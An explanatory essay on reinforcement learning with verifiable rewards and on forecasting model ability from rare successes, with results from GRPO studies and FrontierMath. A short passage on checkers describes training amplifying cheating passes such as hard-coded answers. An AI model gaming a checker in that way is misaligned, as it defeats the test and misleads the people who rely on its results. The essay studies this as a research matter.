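1. Take a batch of problems and have the current model attempt each one several times, typically 8 or 16.
2. Run the checker, which scores each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure.
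3. Subtract the group's average score from each attempt's score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. Adjust the model's parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the base model.
5. Start again with the updated model.

Suppose 2 of 16 attempts at a problem succeed. Each success has an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so the update mostly reinforces the successes. If 14 of the 16 succeed, each success has an advantage of about +0.4 and each failure about −2.6, so the update mostly discourages the two failures. Nobody has to show the model a correct solution, but the model has to find one itself occasionally.

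### The effect in theory

How far this should raise a pass rate depends on the penalty for drifting. In the simplest version, training maximises the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new model's distribution of answers has moved from the base model's. The best trade-off on each problem is to multiply the probability of every correct answer by e^(1/β), leave the incorrect answers alone, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. A pass rate of p becomes

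p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

and dividing by 1 − p′ gives

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

So the odds of success on every problem grow by the same factor, as they do in the Rasch model when ability rises by 1/β. With β = 0.217 the factor is 100, which raises a pass rate from 1% to 50% but leaves a pass rate of zero unchanged.

GRPO differs from this because it divides by the standard deviation. Mroueh showed that each round's optimum multiplies the base model's odds by roughly exp(1/(β√(p(1 − p)))), where p is now the pass rate in the previous round. With β = 1, that is a factor of 7 when the pass rate is 50%, 28 when it is 10%, and about 23,000 when it is 1%. In theory, GRPO therefore favours rare successes even more than the simple version does. Mroueh also proved that if the pass rate converges over many rounds, its limit is above the base model's pass rate, unless the base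 model always succeeds or always fails.

Real training achieves much less than the theory predicts. Mroueh trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, using β = 0.1. At that value, even the simple formula multiplies the odds of success by 22,000, enough to make a one-in-10,000 success more likely than not. But the average pass rate on 1,319 test questions rose only from 21% to 37.5%. The theory assumes that the exact pass rates are known and that training can set the probabilities for each problem separately. In practice, all problems share the same parameters, training uses only a few attempts at each, and these test questions weren't in the training set. As the theory predicted, questions with a pass rate of zero mostly stayed near zero.

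### Why very rare successes teach little

If every attempt in a group fails, every score equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and GRPO gets no training signal from that problem. This is the usual outcome when successes are very rare.

| Pass rate | Chance that 8 attempts include a success | Chance that 16 attempts include a success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 57% | 81% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% |
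| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.16% |

GRPO also loses the extra weight it should give to rare successes, because it estimates the pass rate from the group. A single success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of 3.9 whether the true pass rate is 1% or one in a million.

Going through the training problems repeatedly helps somewhat. Twenty passes with 8 attempts per problem make 160 attempts at each problem, which have an 80% chance of including a success if the pass rate is 1% but only a 15% chance if it is 0.1%. These figures assume a constant pass rate, but the rate will change before the first success because training on other problems changes the same parameters. Whether a very rare success becomes more common therefore depends largely on whether those other problems teach the model something useful for it.

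### Base models catch up when given many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of what RLVR does to rare successes. The researchers compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions, giving both up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most of the base models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family (7, 14 or 32 billion parameters), and one was Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition. For programming and for problems with images, the researchers started from models that had already had some instruction training.

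The trained models did better with one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on all the mathematics benchmarks, and the pattern was similar on programming and visual problems. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. On the 30 AIME problems, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

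With so many attempts, a model could guess some short numerical answers correctly. The researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest correct answers on GSM8K and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 questions. A guessed program is also unlikely to pass a test suite, so luck probably doesn't explain the result.

In a more controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions. They tested it on 821 other problems from the set and on MATH500, a sample of easier competition problems.

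| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps pass@256 had hardly changed, and three of the five other algorithms Yue and colleagues tried ended level with the base model on Omni-MATH or slightly above it. The decline with longer training is clearer. They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce and doesn't teach it new ones, a view that others call sharpening. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did better. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model however many attempts both had.

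If the sharpening view is right, a base model's pass@k at large k roughly caps the pass@1 that RLVR can reach. A forecaster could run the base model a few hundred times on each problem, then treat the problems it never solved as out of reach for RLVR and the rest as problems it might learn to solve reliably.

They would be only candidates, because the trained models scored far below the ceiling of 69.1%, the share of Omni-MATH test problems that the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts. The longest-trained model's average success rate of 28.3% over all the problems implies an average of at most 41% on the ones the base model had solved at least once, and that average includes problems the base model already solved often. One round of RLVR made successes much more common, but it didn't make most of the rare ones reliable.

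The models that outsiders can test have usually been through RLVR already. A rare success in such a model may be one that training has already failed to make common. It is therefore probably a weaker sign of future reliability than the same pass rate in a base model, unless the developer trains the model for longer or starts again from a better base.

### How solid the crossover is

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, re-examined the point at which base models overtake trained ones. Published curves often cross by a small margin, and the estimates for neighbouring values of k reuse the same attempts, so a visible crossing may be noise. Yang required statistical evidence that the trained model was ahead at some smaller k and behind at some larger one. The test covered nine publicly available trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on. Only one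 met this standard, and none did after a correction for the number of models tested.

A tight length limit also hid some of what one base model could do, because base models tend to ramble and the checker marks an unfinished answer as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the base model hit the limit in 31% of its attempts and its trained version in 12%. On the same 1,000 problems, the two models' curves did not cross at that limit, crossed without statistical support at 16,000 tokens, and crossed convincingly at 32,000.

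Yang then tested four models with the 32,000-token limit on 1,060 problems, after removing any that overlapped with one of the main training sets. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model between about 10 and 60 attempts. The results did not show that the two models with 7 billion parameters fell behind within 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, four models trained from one small base model with different versions of GRPO all fell behind it at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096.

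So the effect is real, but RLVR doesn't always produce it. All these models are small compared with the ones that leading companies train, and the evidence doesn't support a loss in the two larger ones, so the result may not hold for larger models.

### How training loses rare successes

Yang's most useful results are for individual problems, which averages hide. One base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Splitting the attempts into two halves gave similar results (53 and 52 successes out of 64 for the first problem, none in either half for the second), so chance doesn't explain the difference. A forecaster who knew only the 11% pass rate could not have told the two problems apart.

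Problems that the base model solved once in 128 to 256 attempts are closer to the cases where people usually apply the heuristic. Among those that improved, the median gain ranged from twofold to sevenfold, depending on the model. A pass rate of 0.8% would thus typically rise to between 1.6% and 5.5%, still far short of a majority. Of all the problems that the base model had solved, 2% to 3% fell to zero observed successes, and these accounted for the entire loss at large k.

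A few large drops in pass rate can outweigh many improvements because pass@k saturates. A problem with a 1% pass rate has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Raising its pass rate to 50% therefore adds only 8 points to its pass@256, while lowering it to 0.01% subtracts 90. Average pass@256 can therefore fall even if most hard problems become easier for the model.

On the collapsed problems, the model finished more than 99% of its attempts normally, without running out of room or garbling its answer. It kept arriving at one wrong answer, often the one that was already the base model's most common. Even when the model started from up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, it still failed on most of these problems.

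In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) offers a theory of such losses. Liu treats a model as using the same mix of strategies on every problem, and training as changing how often it uses each one. Suppose a model uses strategy A 70% of the time and strategy B 30% of the time. Of four problems, A always solves the first three and never the fourth, while B always solves the fourth and never the others. The average pass rate is 60%. If training shifts the mix to 95% A and 5% B, the average rises to 72.5%, but the pass rate on the fourth problem falls from 30% to 5%.

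The theorem generalises this example. If each strategy is the only way to solve some of the problems, then every change that raises pass@1 lowers the pass rate on at least one problem. This can fail if each strategy is only the best way to solve some problem, because training can shift weight to an all-round strategy that does almost as well on each of them. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can favour it without lowering any pass rate. Liu's proof that the base model eventually overtakes the trained one also assumes that only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest problems.

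The paper's conclusion that reinforcement cannot widen what a model can solve is stronger than the theorem supports. Liu assumes that training never makes the model better at carrying out a strategy, and that the model can't learn to use strategy A on one kind of problem and strategy B on another. Liu also shows that if each problem had its own mixture of strategies and training followed the exact gradient, no pass rate would fall. Real models are somewhere in between, since they can learn to recognise types of problem but use the same parameters for all of them. The theorem explains how a loss can happen, but finding out how often it does requires measurements.

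In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) tried to measure where the losses fall by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO three times and comparing each trained model with the base model on 3,000 problems. The losses were concentrated on problems with a base pass rate between about 0.2% and 10%. Zhou points out that a group in which every attempt fails does not reward the wrong answers, so the damage must come from elsewhere. Zhou proposes that updates from other problems make the model's answers less varied before it has sampled the rare solution often enough to reinforce it.

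To test this, Zhou added a safeguard for problems that the base model failed eight times out of eight. On those problems, training no longer rewarded successes and only penalised the model for moving away from the base. The number of rare-success problems lost fell from an average of 654 to 91. On the Omni-MATH test problems, pass@1 rose from 25.1% with ordinary GRPO to 29.0%, and pass@256 from 68.3% to 73.0%. The counts should be treated with some caution, because Zhou also reports an average of only 201 problems lost across all levels of difficulty, which is hard to reconcile with 654 in one subgroup. The study also covers only one family of models. But if the result holds up, training can improve pass@1 while avoiding many of these losses.

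Stopping earlier may also avoid some of them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for twenty passes through the MATH training problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the whole run, problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16% of the training weight to 64%, so most of the late training reinforced successes that were already common.

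### Successes that the base model never showed

Yue and colleagues used benchmarks whose problems a model can answer in a single response. On long tasks, a base model's pass@256 is a much less convincing limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve. On the 20-step task described earlier, a model that gets each step right half the time would almost certainly fail all 256 attempts, but raising its per-step accuracy to 99% would make it succeed on most attempts.

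Training on the complete task wouldn't make successes common, because nearly every group of attempts would contain only failures. Training on shorter tasks that involve the same steps could, because about half of those attempts would succeed. Making individual steps more reliable can thus produce an ability that nobody could have observed in the base model. This may still not work if one of the steps requires something the base model never does.

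In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measured case of new successes. They trained models to turn descriptions of programming problems into formal specifications in the proof-checking language Lean. A formal specification states precisely which outputs are correct. RLVR raised their 27-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on 300 test problems from 18.7% to 65.7%. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model never solved, and missed only one that the starting model did solve. The trained model solved 88.2% of the problems within 8 attempts, more than the 85.7% that the starting model solved within 256.

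This result shows that RLVR can do more than raise the pass rate on problems the starting model already solved within 256 attempts. The starting model may still have had a pass rate of one in several thousand on some of the 33 problems, so the result doesn't prove that the solutions were impossible for it. That possibility hardly matters for forecasting, because someone who had run the starting model 256 times on each of those problems would have seen no successes, and the heuristic would have given no forecast for them.

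Earlier fine-tuning helps to explain the result. Before RLVR, the researchers had fine-tuned the base model on about 19,500 examples, many of them written by stronger models, which raised its pass@1 from 4.5% to 18.7%. A smaller model went from 0.2% to 10.1% through fine-tuning and then to 58.6% through RLVR. On average, then, rare successes did become common within a single project, but this took distillation followed by reinforcement learning.

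Second, the checker gave partial credit. For example, an attempt that did not compile scored 0.1, and one that compiled but failed its tests scored 0.2. In 37% of the groups for the larger model, no attempt fully succeeded, so the model would have learned nothing from those groups under all-or-nothing scoring. With partial credit, scores differed within 88% of them, and the model could learn from its better failures. This avoids much of the problem of very rare successes, provided that someone can define which failures are better.

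Ordinary training also produces new successes, though losses on other problems can hide them. Yuan and colleagues found that some problems their base model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable early in training, while the model stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This can work only if the algorithm learns from failures, for instance by making the model less likely to repeat its wrong answers.

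*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) gives a similar account. It found that RLVR leaves a model's internal representations largely unchanged, so easy problems improve most. Learning hard problems can extend the range of problems the model solves, but it also makes the model forget how to solve some easier ones. On tasks unlike the training data, the model forgets little and pass@k can rise. The results of Yue and colleagues hint at the same pattern. After 150 steps, pass@256 had fallen on the kind of problem used in training and risen on MATH500, though each changed by only about a point.

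*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also tests what RLVR adds. It compares a 4-billion-parameter base model, whose pass@1 on 120 AIME problems was 10.0%, with a GRPO-trained version that scored 19.3%. The researchers let the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. These substitutions made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

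The trained model had learned which few choices to make differently, and where. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, was enough to recover 35% of the gain. Inserting "Wait" according to a fixed rule, to imitate how the trained model checks its work, cut pass@1 to 4.5%. Making the base model favour its own most probable answers didn't consistently improve results on these problems either, so sharpening in that literal sense can't fully explain the gain.

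With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4% and the hybrid 67.5%. The hybrid's lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model fell just short of significance. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that RLVR creates new lines of reasoning. The result does suggest that a model can combine useful decisions learned in training with most of the base model's variety, and that a trained model's own pass@256 understates what it has learned.

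Some of the disagreement over sharpening is about terminology. In one experiment in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026), pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta still call this sharpening, partly because tests of the model's internal activity showed no improvement in how it represents reasoning mistakes. Others would call a rise in pass@256 an expansion of ability. A forecaster can look at which pass rates rise without deciding which term is right.

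Rare successes are most likely to become common when the pass rate is a few per cent and developers train on that kind of problem. At 5%, a group of 16 attempts contains a success more than half the time, so training regularly has something to reinforce. At 0.1%, the outcome depends on help such as partial credit, easier versions of the task or a stronger model's solutions, and without it there is a real chance that the rare successes are lost. Even in the most favourable case, the forecast is safer for a set of problems than for any one of them, given how differently Yang's two AIME problems turned out.

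### What the checker makes possible

All of this requires a checker that can efficiently mark a very large number of attempts. Mroueh lists the usual checks: comparing a final answer with a known one, running a program against tests, and confirming that an output follows a required format. Many problems in mathematics and programming can be checked in the first two ways, which is one reason RLVR has concentrated on those fields.

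Sometimes researchers can build the checker that a task lacks. Earlier work on specifications in Lean had to turn each test case into a theorem and prove it, which was slow and sometimes failed. Wang and colleagues paired each specification with a version that a computer could run directly on the test cases, and added AI judges to check for faults the tests would miss. This made it practical to compute a reward for training on thousands of problems. Experts reviewed 100 specifications that this checker had accepted and confirmed 90 of them.

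The remaining 10 matter because training reinforces whatever the checker accepts. In the simple theory above, the optimum multiplies the probabilities of a true success and a false pass by the same factor. If a model passes 2% of the time and half of those passes come from cheating, training could raise the pass rate to nearly 100% while half the passes still come from cheating. Wang and colleagues guarded against one form of cheating by giving no reward to programs with hard-coded answers.

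Reinforcement learning doesn't directly raise the pass rate on tasks without a reliable checker, such as giving good strategic advice or choosing a worthwhile research question. Models may still improve at these tasks through scaling, or because skills carry over from tasks that do have checkers. But a rare success on one of them is weaker evidence that the next generation of models will succeed often than an equally rare success in programming, at least until someone finds a way to grade the attempts.

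## FrontierMath: problems solved once and problems solved reliably

Mathematics problems with known answers are easy to grade automatically, which makes them suitable for both forecasting and reinforcement learning. Greg Burnham applied his weaker version of the heuristic to FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred such problems. Epoch AI collected them from professional mathematicians and keeps nearly all of them private. In October 2025 Burnham counted the problems that any model had ever solved and estimated how many more were within reach. Models have improved greatly since then, so it is now possible to test his estimate. However, Epoch announced in June 2026 that 42% of the problems had contained errors, which complicates the test.

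### The problems and the checker

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1–3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. The original version had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch made 12 public and reports scores on the remaining 290 in Tiers 1–3 and 48 in Tier 4.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a model receives a problem and the type of answer required. It can reason at length and run Python code, and must submit a short Python function that returns its answer, often an integer or a symbolic expression. A correct answer earns one point, and anything else earns zero.

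Guessing is nearly useless because the answers are typically very large integers or complicated expressions. *FrontierMath*, a reference article on systems-analysis.ru, reports that problem authors aimed for less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing most of the work. A 1% chance per attempt would be too high for repeated sampling, because 32 attempts on each problem would produce false passes on more than a quarter of the benchmark. The true chance seems to be far lower, as one of Burnham's experiments below shows.

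But the checker tests only the answer, so a model can pass without proving anything. Jay Pantone, a mathematician who wrote several Tier 4 problems, judged two early solutions to his problems valid but said both used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. A later model may well repeat these successes, since they weren't lucky guesses, but they are weaker evidence that it will be able to write a proof.

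### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

Burnham ran GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, 32 times on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. He meant to use its high reasoning setting, but a bug caused the runs to use the medium one, which scored two points lower on Epoch's standard set-up. He also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can search the web.

| Runs | GPT-5: solved at least once | Gain from doubling (points) | ChatGPT Agent: solved at least once | Gain from doubling (points) |
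| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29% | – | 27% | – |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | – | – |

Each time the number of GPT-5 runs doubled, the share of problems solved at least once rose by about one point less than it had with the previous doubling. If that pattern continued, 64 runs would add another half a point and further runs would add nothing. Burnham therefore guessed that GPT-5 would stay below 50% however often he ran it, though he couldn't rule out very slow growth that never stopped. Some earlier evidence had suggested that the share grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of runs, so that every doubling adds the same number of points and a model solves nearly everything with enough runs.

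The power law described earlier for pass@k doesn't fit well either. Under that law, −log(pass@k) shrinks by the same proportion each time k doubles. In GPT-5's results it shrinks by about 14%, then 11%, 8%, 6% and 4%. One would expect this flattening if a sizeable group of problems had a pass rate of zero, or one too low to distinguish from zero in 32 runs.

Burnham drew ten problems that no model had solved in any run and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each to see whether any would succeed. All 1,000 attempts failed. If guessing worked 1% of the time, about ten would have succeeded, so this is good evidence that guessing doesn't work on these problems.

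The result is weaker evidence about the ceiling, because ten problems are a small sample of the 125 that no model had solved. If ten of the 125 had been solvable within 100 attempts, a random sample of ten would have missed all of them 42% of the time. If a quarter had been solvable, the sample would have missed them all about 5% of the time. Burnham claimed only that the result ruled out a "gold mine" of solvable problems, which seems right.

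His data also contain fewer rare successes than one might expect from the gap between 29% and 46%. GPT-5's average pass rate on the 134 problems it solved at least once was about 63%. If the figures for fewer than 32 runs are averages over subsets of the runs, as is standard, GPT-5 solved at most about eight problems exactly once. A random half of the runs would miss such a problem half the time, and halving the runs from 32 to 16 loses only four problems. GPT-5 solved most of the other problems in the 134 quite often.

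### How Epoch reached the 70% ceiling

Burnham then pooled every run that Epoch had on record. Besides the GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent runs, the pool included 52 runs of various models from Epoch's public leaderboard, 20 of OpenAI's o4-mini, one of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and six miscellaneous runs. The pooled runs together solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%.

Of the 165 problems, 140 were solved by at least two of these six groups of runs. GPT-5's 32 runs contributed only one problem that no other group had solved, while ChatGPT Agent contributed 14. Burnham's explanation was that only ChatGPT Agent could search the web. Some FrontierMath problems require adapting an obscure result, and a model that can find the result has much less to work out, though it can't simply look up the solution to any of the problems.

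The 14 problems show that a ceiling depends on both the model and its tools. Someone who had tested only GPT-5, without web search, might have concluded that models couldn't solve most of them. Web search helped again in 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the model appeared to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

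Burnham went from the measured 57% to his estimate of 70% in two steps. First, he extrapolated the shrinking gains in the table, which gave up to one more point for GPT-5 and six for ChatGPT Agent. Assuming these gains came from different problems, which raises the ceiling, he arrived at 64%. He had no curve to extrapolate for the remaining models. They had solved only 13 problems that neither GPT-5 nor ChatGPT Agent had solved, so he doubted they would add much more, but he assumed another six points "for the sake of a bottom-line number". He called the whole estimate guesswork.

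That left 30% of the problems outside the ceiling. Epoch had originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, and it knew of uncorrected errors in 2%. Burnham cautiously assumed that 10% were faulty and concluded that about 20% of FrontierMath was probably out of reach for the models of the time.

He also proposed a test for when the best model reached 70%, which Epoch's extrapolation of past scores put in the first half of 2026. Epoch could then check how much of the gain came from problems that some model had already solved. Those gains would be improvements in reliability, while the rest would be a real advance in what models can do. Epoch AI had already found that GPT-5 lacked only reliability on competition problems rated 6 to 7 for difficulty, a level below the hardest Olympiad problems. It scored above 67% on them but solved every one at least once in four tries.

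For FrontierMath, the pass-rate heuristic implies that a later model should solve most of the 165 problems in an ordinary run and score close to 57%. It gives no forecast for the other 125.

### Scores through 2026

The table shows how the best models scored before and after the June 2026 correction. A dash means that no score is given here.

| Model | Tiers 1–3, original | Tier 4, original | Tiers 1–3, corrected | Tier 4, corrected |
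| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 29% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 31% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 52% | 40% | 88% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 87% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 89% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 98% |

Epoch AI ran or graded the tests behind the original scores. Its *GPT-5.4* post and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* give several of these scores, and the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions relayed the last record, set by GPT-5.5 Pro. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports Epoch's results for Fable 5. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, relays the corrected scores for GPT-5.5 Pro from another leaderboard. OpenAI itself tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and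 its *GPT-6 Astra* gives the Tier 4 figure for the newest model.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems and solutions, so its models could in principle have benefited from seeing them. Epoch withholds some problems from OpenAI to check for this. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the withheld problems and 25% of those OpenAI could see. On Tiers 1–3, it solved 42% of the withheld problems and 52% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no sign that leaked answers explain the rise.

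The two halves of the table support opposite conclusions about the forecasts. On the original problems, the record stopped at 52%, below the 57% that models had collectively solved by October and far below the 70% that Epoch's trend implied. On the corrected problems, the best models were close to 90% by June.

### Errors in two-fifths of the problems

The correction began when OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than expected while testing its models, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems, and mathematicians reviewed them one by one. In the new version, which appeared on 12 June 2026, Epoch AI had corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and had removed another 5 and 7, respectively.

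When the answer key is wrong, correct solutions are marked wrong, so neither more attempts nor a better model helps. Two repairs that Epoch made to Tier 4 problems in January 2026, before the full review, show how this can mislead a forecaster. In one problem, the grading program was faulty. When Epoch regraded the old answers, it found that five versions of OpenAI's models had been right, including GPT-5 Pro from the previous autumn. In the other, the problem statement was wrong. Epoch fixed it and gave the problem again to every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, but only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. So a repaired problem may be one that older models could already solve or one that they couldn't.

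Digital Applied lists GPT-5.5 at about 35% (17 of 48 problems) on the original Tier 4 and 72.5% on the corrected one. If GPT-5.5 had failed all 19 faulty problems before and solved all 12 of the repaired ones afterwards, its score would have risen to 29 of 41, or 71%. The actual rise was slightly bigger, so chance or small differences in set-up must have contributed a little, but nearly every fault had probably been making the model lose a point.

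Burnham allowed for errors in 10% of the problems when he estimated the ceiling, but the actual figure for Tiers 1–3 was 43%. Faulty problems could therefore account for all of the 30% he placed outside the ceiling, including the 20% he thought was out of reach. They would also explain why GPT-5's curve flattened so early, since a wrong answer key produces a pass rate of exactly zero. The 1,000 failures on ten unsolved problems may include some correct answers, because at least four of the ten were probably faulty.

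By October 2025, models had solved 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once. The share of problems free of known errors was also 57%, which may be a coincidence. If no model could pass a faulty problem, models had already solved essentially every sound one. But some errors were probably minor enough for a model to give the expected answer anyway, in which case some sound problems remained unsolved. GPT-5.5 Pro's score on Tiers 1–3 rose from 52% to 88%, a gain of about 100 problems, and Epoch had repaired at most 123. Most of the errors therefore seem to have blocked correct answers, which means that Burnham's ceiling mainly measured the quality of the answer key.

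Wrong answer keys are common enough that a forecaster should look for them before calling a problem impossible. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance compared the answers of 12 models from three developers on MMLU's multiple-choice exams. The key was wrong on 63 of 69 disputed questions, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61 of the cases the researchers resolved. Agreement between different developers' models is better evidence of a wrong key than one model giving the same answer repeatedly, because in Yang's reinforcement learning experiments a trained model could settle on a single wrong answer.

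### What the scores still show

The difference between an old score and a new one may partly reflect the correction to the benchmark, but we can calculate the most that the correction could have contributed. In an average run, GPT-5 solved 85 of the original problems in Tiers 1–3. If it had also solved all 123 repaired problems, it would have solved 208 of the 285 private problems in the new version, or 73%. Claude Fable 5 scored 87%, so at least 14 points of its lead must come from a better model or a better set-up. The same calculation for Tier 4 gives GPT-5 Pro at most 18 of 41 problems, or 44%, compared with 98% for GPT-6 Astra.

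A rough check also supports the heuristic's forecast. Fable 5's 87% score means it missed about 37 of the 285 problems. Of the 165 problems that some model had solved by October 2025, at least 160 remained in the new version. Even if all of Fable 5's failures were among those 160, it still solved about 123 of them, or about 77%, in an ordinary run eight months later. The true figure is probably much higher, because some of the failures must have been on problems that no model had solved by October.

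This is weak evidence about the rarest successes, though. GPT-5 had solved at most about eight problems exactly once, and Fable 5 could have failed on all of them without changing the calculation. The results on Tiers 1–3 therefore support Burnham's weaker claim, that a problem some model has solved is likely to become routine, better than they support forecasting from a 3% pass rate.

No one has reported the split he proposed between reliability and new solutions for Tiers 1–3, and Epoch AI's *AI in math*, a list of its publications on the subject, includes no follow-up. The published totals give only a lower limit on new solutions. Fable 5 solved about 248 problems, and models had solved at most 165 of those by October, so no model had previously received credit for at least 83 of them. But Epoch had repaired up to 123 problems in the meantime, so all 83 could be repaired problems, some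 of which earlier models may have answered correctly. To separate the two kinds of gain, Epoch would have to repeat the comparison on only the problems it left unchanged.

### Old and new solutions on Tier 4

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a comparison from October 2025, describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one through the ChatGPT website and one on Epoch's standard set-up. Each run solved six problems, a score of 13%, but only four problems were solved in both, so the two runs together solved eight. A third of the problems solved in each run were therefore not solved in the other. The different set-ups may explain part of this difference.

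In both runs, GPT-5 Pro solved one problem that no other model had ever solved. The pass rate on that problem apparently jumped from near zero in earlier models to fairly high, without a period of rare successes that a forecaster could have spotted.

Later reports let us compare problems that some model had already solved with problems that none had. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives this split for GPT-5.2 Pro, and the other two rows follow from Epoch's totals.

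| Model | Solved, of those a model had solved before | Solved, of those no model had solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs) | 7 of 8 | 1 of 40 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (one run) | 11 of 13 | 4 of 35 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (one run) | 17 of 18 | 1 of 30 |

Each new model solved at least 85% of the problems that had been solved before and at most 11% of the rest. This is the best evidence from FrontierMath that a single past success on a problem helps predict whether the next model will solve it.

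Two things make it look stronger than it is. The right-hand column includes up to 19 faulty problems, on which a correct answer may have received no credit. The previously solved problems include many that were already easy for the best models, and some first solved by models closely related to the one being tested. For example, GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the number theorist Ken Ono that another version of GPT-5.2 had solved shortly before.

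New solutions also contributed more to the record scores than the table shows. GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record from nine problems to 15. Four of the extra six had never been solved by any model, so most of the improvement came from new solutions rather than greater reliability. GPT-5.4 Pro solved three more problems than GPT-5.2 Pro, but only one of the three was new.

The Tier 4 results also include at least one rare success of the kind the heuristic relies on. In the spring of 2026, Epoch AI ran another version of GPT-5.4 ten more times, and in one of those runs the model solved a problem by Bartosz Naskręcki that no model had solved before. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, missing only one of the 41 private problems in the corrected tier. Unless the missed problem was Naskręcki's, or Epoch had removed his from the tier, models went from solving it in one of ten runs to solving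 it in an ordinary run within about half a year.

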